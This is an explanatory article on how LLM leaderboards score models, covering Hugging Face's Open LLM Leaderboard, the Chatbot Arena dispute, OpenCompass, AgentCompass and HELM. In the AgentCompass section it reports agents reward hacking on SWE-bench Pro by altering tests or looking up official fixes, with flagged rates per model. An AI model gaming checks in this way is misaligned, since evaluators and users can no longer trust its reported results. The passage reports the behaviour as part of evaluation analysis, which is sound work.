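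normalised score = 100 × (score − chance) / (100 − chance), with a minimum of 0

Hugging Face illustrated the effect with two weak models and two hard tests. One test requires models to write their answers, so random guessing would score 0, while the other gives two options per question, so guessing would score 50 on average.

| Model | Written test | Two-option test | Raw average | After normalising | New average |
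|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 52 | 26 | 0 and 4 | 2 |
| B | 10 | 40 | 25 | 10 and 0 | 5 |

Model A has the higher raw average, but Model B has the higher normalised average. The normalised ranking seems right, because neither model does meaningfully better than guessing on the two-option test, while B does solve some of the written problems.

Without the minimum of 0, B's 40 would become −20 and its average −5, so A would lead by 7 points instead of 1. Hugging Face reasonably treats 40 as an unlucky guess that deserves no penalty, but the rule lets models gain points from lucky guessing without losing any from unlucky guessing. Most BBH tasks have 250 questions (Kearns, 2025, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*), and many of them offer two options. On a task like this, the standard error for a model that guesses is 3.2 raw points, or 6.3 normalised points.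 With negative scores raised to 0, models that guess would average about 2.5 normalised points.

Normalising also changes how much each benchmark counts. Above chance, each extra raw point adds 1 normalised point on a test with written answers, 1.11 on a test with ten answer options, 1.33 with four and 2 with two. Three extra raw points on GPQA therefore count as much as four on MATH. Normalising changes which tests look hardest, too. MATH and MMLU-Pro had the lowest raw averages, but the lowest normalised averages were on MATH and GPQA, where most models did little better than guess. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B-Instruct topped the first published ranking with an average of 43.02, compared with 36.67 for Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

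As with the first leaderboard, displayed scores were hard to recompute. In *Can't reproduce Open LLM Leaderboard v2 normalized scores*, the user schnell18 started from Hugging Face's results file for Llama-2-7b and could match only the BBH and MuSR scores. For MMLU-Pro, schnell18 got 18.61, while the leaderboard showed 9.57. The user's code had set the random-guessing score to 0. With the correct value of 10, the normalization formula gives 100 × (18.61 − 10)/90 = 9.57.

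The IFEval discrepancy was more serious. The file gave 18.5% for prompts on which the model obeyed every instruction and 31.9% for individual instructions, while the leaderboard showed 25.19. Another user noticed that this is the average of the two. The gap on MATH probably also comes from averaging, since the published 1.21 matches 16 correct answers out of 1,324, while schnell18 had averaged over subjects. The published numbers were probably right, but readers had to guess how they were calculated.

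### Right answers marked wrong

MATH had a worse problem, because its marking program rejected correct answers. When the leaderboard opened, Hugging Face noticed that chat models sometimes scored much lower on MATH than the base models they came from, and suggested that some chat training damages mathematical ability by making models too wordy. Eight months later, Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) attributed many low scores to the marking errors instead.

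The program worked in three stages, and each stage missed some answers. It first searched for the closing sentence used in the prompt's five solved examples: "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." A model got no credit if it ended with "So it's 1/9" or put its answer in a box, the usual convention in mathematical typesetting, even if its working was sound.

If the program found an answer, it used SymPy, a software library for algebra, to convert the text into a mathematical expression. The conversion failed on intervals, matrices and percentages. From the equation of a plane, 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0, the program kept only the 0.

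Finally, it compared the expression with the reference answer. It did not accept 0.333333 for 1/3 or "k = 1" for 1, and it failed to match equal sets that were written differently.

Hugging Face replaced this program with one of its own, Math-Verify, and rescored all 3,751 models submitted up to then. On average, a model got credit for 61 more of the 1,324 problems, a gain of 4.66 points. Algebra scores rose most, by 8.27 points, probably because algebra questions often have several solutions, so the answer must be a set. A few models gained nearly 90 points on the algebra or prealgebra questions.

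The gains were very unequal, so the ranking changed. Qwen models more than doubled their scores on MATH, and DeepSeek models, which usually box their answers, almost tripled theirs. Nvidia's AceMath models moved to the top of the mathematics ranking. In the overall ranking, the first four places stayed the same, but many models further down climbed 200 places or more.

A small rise in the average can produce a jump of that size. MATH made up a sixth of the average, so a gain of 30 points on it adds 5 points overall, enough to pass many of the several thousand models in the table. The old rule also made MATH partly a test of following a prescribed format, which IFEval already tested.

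Hugging Face found the fault because the Qwen models scored far below their developer's published results. Lambert had argued that independent testing keeps developers honest, but in this case a developer's results revealed an error in the independent test. Hugging Face corrected the whole table this time, which it had not done for the colon problem in GSM8K. The MATH faults all arose after a model had finished writing, so its answers were intact, unlike many of those on DROP.

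### Electricity and emissions

By January 2025 Hugging Face had tested more than 3,000 models on the new leaderboard, and it published an estimate of the carbon dioxide each one had caused. The method, described in Hugging Face's *CO₂ Emissions and Models Performance* (2025), combines three quantities:

emissions = hours of evaluation × power draw × carbon intensity of the electricity

Every model ran on the same kind of eight-GPU machine, so differences in CO₂ emissions between models come from differences in running time. With illustrative figures of 5 kilowatts for the machine and 0.25 kg of CO₂ per kilowatt-hour, each hour of testing adds 1.25 kg of CO₂.

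The analysis covered 2,742 models of known size from common families. Larger models generally caused more emissions, but their scores rose less than in proportion. Among models that users had fine-tuned or merged, the best with fewer than 10 billion parameters reached an average score of 35 with under 5 kg of emissions, while the best scores at any size were around 45. Mixture-of-experts models use only part of their parameters for each token and should therefore need little compute, but they often took so long to run that their scores were low for their emissions.

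Answer length seems to explain much of the rest. On IFEval the harness set no stop sequence, so a model that did not end its own answer continued to the limit of 1,280 tokens. When asked for a Japanese travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B repeated a made-up rule about short words for 5,475 characters. The base version of Qwen2-72B also rambled, and it used far more energy than the models fine-tuned from it. But the developers' own fine-tunes of the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 used twice as much energy as the base models, and models of around 7 billion parameters showed no consistent trend.

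Hugging Face had no separate figures for each benchmark, so it could not confirm that IFEval and MATH were responsible. It also suggested that some fine-tunes may have been quick because they had seen the test questions in training and so stopped early. The estimates apply only to Hugging Face's own machines and software, and a company that serves the same model to customers would run it quite differently.

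### Picking the best of many entries

In a table with thousands of entries, the top score tends to overstate its model's ability, even if nobody cheats. Suppose 100 models are equally good, and each score includes an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest score will then be about 2.5 points too high on average. With ten models the figure is 1.5 points, and with a thousand it is 3.2.

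The top score is overstated less when the models are related. Many entries on the leaderboard were fine-tunes or merges of a few base models, and models with the same base tend to miss the same questions, so their scores share much of their chance error. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, only the unshared part can put one of these models ahead of another, and the overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.75, the top score among 100 equally good models with the same base is overstated by 1.25 points instead of 2.5. The shared error still affects comparisons between models with different bases, because it raises or lowers all the scores from one base together.

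That correlation is realistic. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured it in 45 families on the second leaderboard, using answers to MMLU-Pro, and found a median of 0.746. But the correlation depends heavily on which score is used. For five fine-tunes of a small Qwen model, it was 0.90 when they pooled all the questions from MMLU and GSM8K, but 0.46 when they averaged the two benchmark scores.

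The difference comes from the lengths of the tests. GSM8K has 1,319 questions and MMLU has 14,042, so a GSM8K score has much more random error, yet both count equally in the average. GSM8K supplied 9% of the questions but 91% of the variance. When a leaderboard gives short and long tests equal weight, much of its noise therefore comes from the short ones. The 0.46 also depends on what is assumed to be randomly sampled. It rose to 0.92 when the researchers treated whole MMLU subjects, rather than single questions, as the random sample.

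Yang and Chen were mainly concerned with the possibility that a developer tests many variants of a model in private and submits only the best one. The submitted model then needs a larger lead over a rival before the lead is evidence that it is better, but outsiders don't know how many variants there were or how similar they were. So for each assumed correlation between variants, they calculated the largest number of hidden variants at which a published lead would still count as evidence.

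They applied this to the first leaderboard, with 395 models and 28,659 questions, and compared neighbouring models from different providers. In 391 of the 394 comparisons, the gap was not significant on an ordinary test, even before allowing for hidden variants. The typical gap was 0.17 of its standard error. This is the paper's most useful result for readers of a leaderboard, because it doesn't depend on assumptions about what developers do in private.

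Allowing for the choice among variants makes a large difference to the three leads that passed. An ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level requires a gap of 1.64 standard errors. If a developer chose the best of 27 variants, the safest correction, which makes no assumption about correlation, raises that to about 2.9. The top model's lead was 2.61, so it would pass only if the hidden variants had a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 once the researchers allowed for uncertainty in their other estimates. On a small sample from the second leaderboard, the top model's lead of 2.44 failed the correction, while the fourth-place model's lead of 3.01 passed. Only five of the top 30 passed even the ordinary test.

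None of this is evidence that anyone on the leaderboard used the tactic. Kearns notes that results there became public on submission and could not change afterwards, so developers could not withdraw a bad score. They could still run the same public tests on their own machines before submitting.

### Near ties and the choice of questions

In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) tested whether close rankings hold when a benchmark's questions change but its subjects and difficulty stay the same. They used answers from 1,823 to 5,000 models for each of five benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and BBH.

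Their method comes from research on exam fairness, which looks for questions that favour one group of candidates over another of equal ability. Here the groups were model families such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma. They split the models' owners into two halves. Using the models from one half, they kept the 50% of questions in each benchmark that least favoured any family, and weighted them so that every topic and difficulty level counted as much as before. They then scored the other half's models on this shorter version, and repeated the process with the halves swapped. For comparison, they made 1,000 random selections of questions with the same length and composition.

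The overall rankings hardly changed, with Kendall's tau between 0.90 and 0.95. The order of two models was much less stable when they came from different families and their original scores were within one point of each other.

| Benchmark | Near ties reversed, least family-dependent questions | Near ties reversed, random questions (median) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BBH | 42.1% | 25.2% |
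| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| Winogrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

If the order on the new selection were unrelated to the old one, about half of the pairs would reverse. On MMLU-Pro nearly that many did, so a lead of less than a point is very weak evidence of which of two models from different families would lead on a somewhat different set of questions. The random selections show that part of this instability comes from using fewer questions, and on Winogrande all of it does.

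Near ties within a single family also reversed about 10 points more often than under random selection, so family differences don't fully explain the result. With a different statistical adjustment for ability, the excess on the first four benchmarks fell to between 7.5 and 23.1 points. No family gained consistently across the benchmarks, and Zheng and Yang do not regard their selection as a fairer test than the original. Their result still supports treating a gap of less than a point between models from different families as a tie unless someone has checked it on other questions.

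### The Chatbot Arena dispute

The figure of 27 hidden variants comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), the best-known argument about private testing on the Chatbot Arena, where a statistical model turns people's votes into ratings. The paper reported that Meta tested that many private variants there before it released Llama 4, and that a few large companies could test many versions and publish only the best. The conference version adds that the one model Meta made public took second place.

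The Arena's operator said in a statement, quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made clearer that this entry was a version of the model customised to please human voters. The operator promised to add the downloadable version.

Singh and colleagues used a simulation to estimate the benefit of private testing, but their paper gives inconsistent estimates. Its summary says that ten variants raise the best score by about 100 points, while the main text says that 20 variants raise it by about 50. In a real experiment, they also entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

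LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depended on a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily, and put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. It said that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped, that any developer could test privately if there was capacity, and that the policy had been public since March 2024. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the published model's score as provisional until that model had received 2,000 new votes.

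Both sides had an interest in the outcome, and several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models. The operator has the better argument about the size of the effect. The 17-point gap between the identical copies is about what chance would produce when each score has an error margin of roughly 20 points. But a developer who publishes the best of many attempts is exploiting this kind of chance, so the objection does not make the practice harmless.

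On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a lucky score was permanent because each model answered a fixed set of questions once, and no later data corrected the result. On the Arena, new votes gradually correct a lucky rating, but they do not correct for a variant that suits the Arena's voters especially well. Whether such a variant is a better model depends on what the reader wants it for.

### Closure and Community Evals

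The leaderboard stopped taking submissions on 13 March 2025, with results for 4,576 models. According to Kearns's summary of their closing notice, the maintainers ended it because models were getting better at reasoning and at working as agents, and the six benchmarks measured neither. Fourrier, who led the evaluation team, counts about 11,000 models across both leaderboards over two years.

The reasons are consistent with how the tests worked. A model trained to reason at length before answering could not do so on the four multiple-choice benchmarks. Letting it write a few thousand tokens for every question would have required many times as much computing, and the leaderboard relied on a cluster's spare hours.

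The day after the leaderboard closed, burtenshaw, of Hugging Face, recommended specialised leaderboards run by other groups, including the Chatbot Arena and one for agents, and argued that sharing the work was more sustainable than relying on one company. A user who had trained models for the old leaderboard replied angrily that these mostly listed big providers' models and left independent developers with nowhere to compare their own.

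In February 2026 Hugging Face introduced Community Evals, a decentralised system for reporting benchmark scores. The site collects scores stored with each model's files and ranks them on the page of each participating benchmark. Developers can report scores for their own models, and other users can propose scores for any model, which the site labels as coming from the community. The benchmark's maintainers publish the test settings so that others can repeat a run, and a badge marks scores that come with evidence that the run followed those settings. This evidence can confirm how someone obtained a score, but not whether the model had already seen the questions or whether the developer tested other variants first and reported only the best.

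The new scheme can cover more benchmarks than one research cluster could, and it gives independent developers a place to post results again, provided they pay for the computing themselves. But the scores no longer all come from one harness on one kind of machine. Kearns could directly compare complete BBH results for 4,395 models from the old leaderboard, and Hugging Face could rescore every model when it discovered that its scoring program was rejecting boxed answers. With self-reported scores, each contributor would have to make that correction separately.

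## OpenCompass

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, has run OpenCompass since 2023. It still runs every model through the same set of tests, which Hugging Face stopped doing in 2025. Unlike Hugging Face, it also tests closed models, using their owners' paid online services.

According to the project's page, the name OpenCompass covers a toolkit, a directory and a set of leaderboards. The toolkit is a harness that anyone can download, with more than 100 datasets built in. Users look up benchmarks in the directory, CompassHub, and see the leaderboards on the CompassRank website. A score "from OpenCompass" may therefore come from the laboratory's own leaderboard or from anyone who has run the toolkit with their own settings.

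### Public and unpublished questions

CompassRank's academic leaderboard uses public benchmarks. According to OpenCompass' *Guide to Reproducing CompassAcademic Leaderboard Results*, the laboratory usually updates it every two weeks. It adds new models promptly and removes those released more than six months to a year ago.

It also replaces benchmarks when they near saturation. An older version, the *CompassAcademic Leaderboard*, averaged eight benchmarks, including BBH, a selection of MATH problems and the programming test HumanEval. The laboratory has since dropped these three and added Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very difficult questions written by subject experts. A model's average can therefore change even if the model stays the same, so averages from different dates are not comparable.

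Another CompassRank leaderboard uses questions that the laboratory keeps private. The team announced the January 2026 edition, which ranked 26 models, in *Gemini-3-Pro-Preview登顶,大模型迈入Agent元年* (司南, or Sinan, OpenCompass's Chinese name, 2026). A new edition is due every three months. The questions included real requests from users of the laboratory's chatbot arena, problems from recent programming contests and hard academic questions. In one of the few published examples, the model must find the probability that five playing cards show more suits than ranks (223/8330).

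The team ran every test four times and averaged the results. Mathematics and tool use (calling outside software correctly) each count for a quarter of the total, and language, reasoning, knowledge and coding each count for an eighth.

OpenCompass' *CompassBench 介绍* explains that since July 2024 the laboratory has published this leaderboard's marking rules and some sample questions. The laboratory keeps the real questions private, which makes it harder to train a model on them. Training on them is still possible, because testing a closed model means sending the questions to its owner's servers. The privacy also prevents outsiders from recomputing the scores or looking for marking faults like those users found in DROP and GSM8K. The laboratory warns that unstable services and filters for sensitive words may leave some questions unanswered, so a commercial model's score can partly reflect its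 filter.

For the academic leaderboard, some data on individual questions seems to be public. By default, the toolkit saves every answer and whether it was right. On Hugging Face, OpenCompass lists a dataset called "compass_academic_predictions" with 4.42 million rows. The name suggests that it holds models' answers from the academic leaderboard, which a researcher would need to build a response matrix. But the listing doesn't show which models it covers or when the laboratory tested them.

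### From configuration to summary

A run starts with a configuration file that names the models, the benchmarks, the prompts and the scoring method. The toolkit pairs every model with every benchmark, so ten models and six benchmarks make 60 pairs.

OpenCompass then splits the pairs into tasks that can run independently. One splitting method, described in its *Efficient Evaluation* documentation, estimates each benchmark's workload. It counts a question with a written answer as 20 units, and a question scored by likelihood as one unit per option. With the default limit of 2,000 units per task, a benchmark of 12,000 questions with ten options each becomes 120 tasks if the model writes its answers and 60 if the harness scores the options. The documentation rightly calls this estimate "rather crude", since a one-word answer and a 30,000-token chain of reasoning both count as 20 units.

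A scheduler sends the tasks to a computing cluster, tracks them and restarts any that fail. Each task loads its model, builds the prompts and saves the answers. Marking tasks then compare the answers with the reference answers, and a final program calculates the averages and writes the summary table. The run saves the exact settings, the answers, the marks and the summary in a folder.

Splitting a benchmark across machines shortens the wait for results, but it doesn't reduce the total computing. Suppose a model takes 5 minutes to load and 200 minutes to answer a benchmark. One machine finishes in 205 minutes. If forty machines each take a fortieth of the questions, they finish in 10 minutes but use 400 minutes of machine time in total, because every machine has to load the model.

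One machine running all 40 tasks in turn takes the full 400 minutes. A user raised this problem in *Loading the same model multiple times in opencompass*, after dividing MMLU into 40 tasks and noticing that loading the model took about as long as answering the questions. A maintainer confirmed that each task reloads the model and advised using fewer, larger tasks on a single machine.

In March 2026 the developers added a way to start scoring finished answers while the cluster is still generating others, which also saves time but doesn't reduce the amount of computing.

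### Rules, a judge, or both

OpenCompass can mark answers by rules, with an LLM judge, or with a cascade that combines them.

The rules extract an option letter, search for a pattern in the text or compare two mathematical expressions. They cost almost nothing to run. When they fail, it is usually by rejecting a correct answer in an unexpected format, as Hugging Face's MATH program did with boxed answers. They can also accept a wrong answer, for example by extracting a letter that the model mentioned only to rule it out.

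A judge model handles unexpected formats better. In the template in OpenCompass' *LLM as Judge Evaluation*, the judge receives the question, the reference answer and the tested model's answer, and returns "A" for correct or "B" for incorrect. The academic leaderboard uses the laboratory's own judge, CompassVerifier-32B. Rerunning the leaderboard also requires running this model, which LMDeploy's *Model Evaluation Guide* spreads over two GPUs. A judge can reject correct answers as well as accept incorrect ones, and it may wrongly accept an answer because it is well argued.

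In a cascade, the rules grade every answer and the judge reads only the ones the rules reject. In a hypothetical example, if a model gives 1,000 answers and the rules accept 700, the judge reads the other 300, which cuts the cost of judging by 70%. The saving is smaller for weak models because the rules reject more of their answers.

To see which errors get through, suppose also that 800 of the 1,000 answers are really correct.

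| Outcome | Really correct | Really wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rules accept | 695 | 5 |
| Rules reject, judge accepts | 100 | 10 |
| Rules and judge both reject | 5 | 185 |

The model would score 70% under the rules alone. It scores 81% under the cascade, much closer to the true 80%. But the judge can only raise the score, because it checks only the answers that the rules rejected. The five wrong answers in the top row still count as correct, as do the ten that the judge wrongly accepts. A cascade therefore helps when the rules are too strict, but slightly increases the error when they are too lenient.

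OpenCompass also offers a parallel mode, in which the rules and the judge both mark all 1,000 answers and an answer counts as correct if either accepts it. If the judge always gives the same verdict on the same answer, this mode accepts the same 810 answers as the cascade. It should then be no more lenient than the cascade, although the documentation warns that parallel mode can make marking more lenient.

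The parallel mode more than triples the judging cost by having the judge also check the 700 answers that the rules accepted. An evaluator could use these extra verdicts to find some of the five false acceptances and repair the rules, although the judge's rejections of these answers do not change the combined score.

### A lead of 0.14 points

The *OpenCompass* technical report, revised in June 2026, includes an undated academic leaderboard of 52 models. The table contains models from early 2026, such as GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.5, but its only Claude model is Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025. It lacks GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, all of which the laboratory had tested on other benchmarks by July, when it described its new software for agents in *AgentCompass* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026). The table is therefore out of date as a guide to the best models, but it is a good example for showing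 how to read an average.

GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, comes second with 78.98. OpenAI's GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, comes third with 78.84. Here are their results on each benchmark, with an approximate standard error for each difference.

| Benchmark | Questions | GLM-5 | GPT-5 (high) | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 541 | 93.16 | 94.64 | −1.48 | 1.5 |
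| HLE, text questions only | 2,154 | 28.13 | 28.51 | −0.38 | 1.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 198 | 85.35 | 86.36 | −1.01 | 3.5 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 30 | 95.83 | 94.06 | +1.77 | 5.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | about 12,000 | 85.23 | 86.21 | −0.98 | 0.45 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 175 | 86.19 | 83.24 | +2.95 | 3.8 |
| Average | | 78.98 | 78.84 | +0.14 | 1.3 |

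The technical report doesn't give most of these question counts. The laboratory's copy of AIME 2025 has 30 problems, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* gives 198 questions for GPQA Diamond, and LLM Stats gives over 12,000 for MMLU-Pro. The other counts are inferences from the scores. The scores also suggest how often the laboratory repeated each test. For example, every AIME score in the table matches a whole number of correct answers out of 960, which fits 30 problems asked 32 times each. The GPQA scores fit four runs and the LiveCodeBench scores fit six.

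The standard errors come from the formula for right-or-wrong answers and assume that the two models' errors are unrelated. They don't account for repeated runs, so they are too large for GPQA, AIME and LiveCodeBench. Repeated runs reduce the standard error most when a model has the same chance of success on every problem. If this were true for all three benchmarks, the standard error of the average difference would fall from 1.3 to about 0.55, which is still nearly four times the gap between the two models.

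Comparing the models question by question could reduce the error further, but not by enough for the table to show which model is better. Their IFEval scores are eight prompts apart. Even if the models agreed on all the other IFEval prompts and the remaining five benchmarks contributed no error, those eight prompts would give the average difference a standard error of 0.09. GLM-5's lead would then be 1.7 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96.

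GPT-5 leads on four of the six benchmarks, but GLM-5 ranks higher overall because it leads by more on the other two. Leaving out either AIME or LiveCodeBench would put GPT-5 ahead. GPT-5's lead on MMLU-Pro, at 2.2 standard errors, is the only difference in the table that would pass an ordinary significance test. Even that is weak evidence, because with six comparisons there is a greater chance that at least one would pass by luck.

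With the benchmarks weighted equally, each of the 30 AIME problems is worth 0.56 points of the overall average and each MMLU-Pro question is worth 0.0014, so one AIME problem counts as much as 400 MMLU-Pro questions. GLM-5's lead over GPT-5 is about a quarter of the value of one AIME problem. GPT-5 would have taken second place if GLM-5 had failed nine more of its 960 AIME attempts.

AIME also accounts for about half the variance behind the 1.3-point standard error, and MMLU-Pro for 0.3%. Counting every question equally would put GPT-5 ahead by 0.9 points, but MMLU-Pro would then make up about four fifths of the result. Neither weighting is correct in general. Someone who wants a model for office work has little reason to give AIME, a mathematics competition, a sixth of the total weight. Fifteen of the 52 models also already score above 90 on it.

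Equal weighting also makes MMLU-Pro expensive for what it adds to the average. By these counts, the laboratory collects about 17,500 answers from each model, 12,000 of them for MMLU-Pro. At an illustrative 5,000 tokens per answer and $5 per million tokens, the answers cost about $440 per model, or $23,000 for the whole table. Using a random tenth of MMLU-Pro would remove 10,800 answers per model and raise the standard error of the average difference only from 1.32 to 1.34. The results for individual subjects would lose much more precision.

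First place is more certain. Gemini 3 Pro Preview leads GLM-5 by 2.34 points. Of those, 1.64 come from HLE, where it scores 37.98 against 28.13, a gap of about seven standard errors. It also led the January 2026 leaderboard with unpublished questions, so its position doesn't depend on one set of tests.

Some entries look odd. GPT-5-mini scores 70.24 on MMLU-Pro, nearly 5 points below GPT-5-nano, a smaller model that it beats on the other five benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has 12,000 questions, so chance cannot explain the gap, but missing answers or a marking fault could. If GPT-5-mini had scored 82.42, as the older OpenAI model o4-mini did, it would have ranked tenth instead of fifteenth.

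ERNIE-4.5-300B, from the Chinese company Baidu, has the lowest HLE score in the table, 3.81, but scores 82.95 on GPQA, slightly above OpenAI's o3. The mismatch might come from a fault, GPQA questions in its training data, or an unusual mix of abilities, but readers can't tell which from the averages.

An independent rerun could settle such cases. The laboratory makes this easier than many organisations do, because it publishes the leaderboard's current configuration file and the judge model. But the file changes with the leaderboard, so checking an old table requires the old version, and the owners of closed models may have changed those models since. An outside team would also need to know which limit on answer length applied to each model. The guide lists two common limits, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, and a model that reasons at length could lose marks under the lower one.

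### AgentCompass

The six academic benchmarks test single answers. In September 2026 the laboratory released AgentCompass, separate software for testing agents, with more than 30 benchmarks. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line.

AgentCompass lets the evaluator choose the benchmark, the environment and the scaffold independently. The environment is the isolated computer on which the agent works. The scaffold, which AgentCompass calls a harness, is the program that turns a model into an agent by giving it instructions, carrying out its tool calls and returning the results. On a programming benchmark, the agent might edit code in one environment, and AgentCompass then applies the changes to a clean copy of the project and runs the tests there. AgentCompass records every step and saves partial results. If a run breaks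 off, AgentCompass repeats only the tasks that failed for technical reasons, which matters because agent tasks cost far more than ordinary questions.

*AgentCompass* reports results for seven models on eight benchmarks, averaged over three runs. The team ran some benchmarks with two scaffolds. These are the scores on SWE-bench Multilingual, in which agents fix reported bugs in software projects written in several programming languages.

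| Model | Mini-SWE-agent scaffold | OpenHands scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 82.0 | 81.8 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8 | 77.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.0 | 77.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.3 | 78.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-pro | 72.4 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44.0 | 63.0 |

Scores for four of the models hardly change, but Gemini gains 19 points with OpenHands, while DeepSeek loses nearly 11 and drops from fifth place to last. For these two models, the score reflects the scaffold as much as the model. A company choosing a coding agent would do better to compare combinations of model and scaffold than to choose each separately.

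The team also compared its results with published scores, and many did not match. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder programming benchmark, GLM-5.2 with OpenHands scored 15.0 points above the published figure, and DeepSeek-V4-pro with the same scaffold scored 13.6 points below. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.7 points below the published figure on DeepSearchQA, a test of web research. This comparison may understate the mismatch, because when both the model's developer and the benchmark's official leaderboard had published a score, the team used the one closer to its own.

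The team suggests that different scaffold versions, or adjustments to a scaffold for a particular benchmark, may explain the gaps. The team's own choices probably contributed too. It ran GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-pro in compressed versions, which store parameters less precisely. On τ³-bench, a test of customer service, the tested model also simulated the customer, so its score depends partly on how well it does that.

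A high score can also come from cheating. The team searched the records of successful programming tasks for suspected reward hacking, in which the agent passes by a shortcut such as changing the tests or looking up the official fix. On SWE-bench Pro with Mini-SWE-agent, the team flagged 39.1% of GLM-5.2's successes, 9.7% of Claude Opus 4.8's and 0.8% of DeepSeek-V4-pro's.

GLM-5.2 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on this test by 78.8 to 66.2. Removing every flagged success would reverse their order, leaving GLM-5.2 with about 48 and Claude with about 60. That correction is extreme, because the team flagged any action that looked like a shortcut, whether or not it helped, and some of the flagged agents would have passed the tests anyway.

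## HELM and how much testing its rankings need

OpenCompass ranks models by a single average. In November 2022, Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) took a broader approach with its Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), which measured several qualities of each model on the same tests. HELM was expensive to run, and within a year researchers at IBM were studying how much of that testing its rankings needed.

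### Scenarios and metrics

A scenario in HELM is a combination of task, subject area and language, such as answering questions about news stories in English. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues tested 30 models from 12 organisations on 42 scenarios. Twenty-six covered particular skills and risks, such as reasoning or writing disinformation. The team measured up to seven qualities on the other 16, the core scenarios.

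| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | How good the answers are |
| Calibration | Whether the model's probabilities match how often it is right |
| Robustness | Accuracy after changes to the question such as typos |
| Fairness | Accuracy after changes such as a switch of dialect |
| Bias | Uneven treatment of social groups in the model's text |
| Toxicity | Offensive content in the model's text |
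| Efficiency | The time and computing the model needs |

The team measured 98 of the 112 possible combinations of 16 scenarios and seven metrics. The extra metrics sometimes revealed a weakness that accuracy missed. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and films, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia had the third-best accuracy, 72.6%. Its accuracy fell to 38.9% when the questions were altered with typos and similar changes. Accuracy, robustness and fairness correlated strongly across all the scenarios, however, so such cases were exceptions.

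Before HELM, the average model had results on 17.9% of the core scenarios. Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model had no tests in common. HELM raised the average to 96% and gave every model the same simple style of prompt with five solved examples. This made the scores comparable, although Liang and colleagues warned that a model with a poor result might do well with another kind of prompt. They also published every prompt and answer.

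### The cost of the first release

HELM's first release took 4,939 runs, each testing one model on one scenario. The models processed 12.2 billion tokens in 17.4 million queries. Liang and colleagues report $38,001 in fees for the commercial models and about 19,500 GPU hours for the open ones. At an illustrative $2 per GPU hour, the open models would have cost about $39,000, bringing the total to roughly $77,000.

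That is about 580,000 queries per model, compared with roughly 17,500 answers per model on the OpenCompass table. HELM used so many partly because it asked each model questions with three different sets of solved examples and repeated many of the questions with typos or other changes.

According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, the fee for testing a model ranged from $85 for a small OpenAI coding model to $10,926 for J1-Jumbo, from the Israeli company AI21 Labs. J1-Jumbo accounted for more than a quarter of the total fees. The open models needed between 540 and 4,200 GPU hours each.

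These figures leave out the preparation. Together AI, which supplied the computing for the ten open models, reported in *Benchmarking language models using the Together Research Computer* that all the tests and tuning took more than 60,000 GPU hours. If the HELM paper's 19,500 hours cover only the final run, preparing the tests took twice as much computing as running them.

### Later editions

A year later the Stanford team released a cheaper version, *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023). They called the original "quite heavyweight" and used one set of solved examples instead of three. They dropped the robustness and fairness tests, whose results had mostly followed accuracy, and the calibration tests, because many companies no longer revealed their models' probabilities. They dropped one information-retrieval test only because it cost too much.

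HELM Lite takes at most 1,000 questions per scenario, and only five of MMLU's 57 subjects. These cuts made room for medicine, law and translation, which the original HELM had not covered. GPT-4 came first, ahead of the newer GPT-4 Turbo, which followed the required answer format less well. The team defended strict marking by arguing that software reading a model's output needs the right format too. That is a fair reason to test formatting, but strict marking makes the ranking harder to use for someone who only wants to know which model gives better answers.

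Stanford CRFM later opened HELM Capabilities, a leaderboard for general ability, and several specialised ones. The software's home page, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA, IFEval and WildBench among the benchmarks it can run. All but WildBench were also on the second Open LLM Leaderboard.

The specialised editions are much smaller than the original. HELM Long Context, from September 2025, uses 100 questions for each of five tests of long documents and conversations. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) describes a leaderboard of seven Arabic benchmarks with at most 1,000 questions from each part. CRFM produced it with the company Arabic.AI, whose own model came first overall and on six of the seven benchmarks. The company had an interest in that result, but outsiders can check it because CRFM published all the requests and answers here too.

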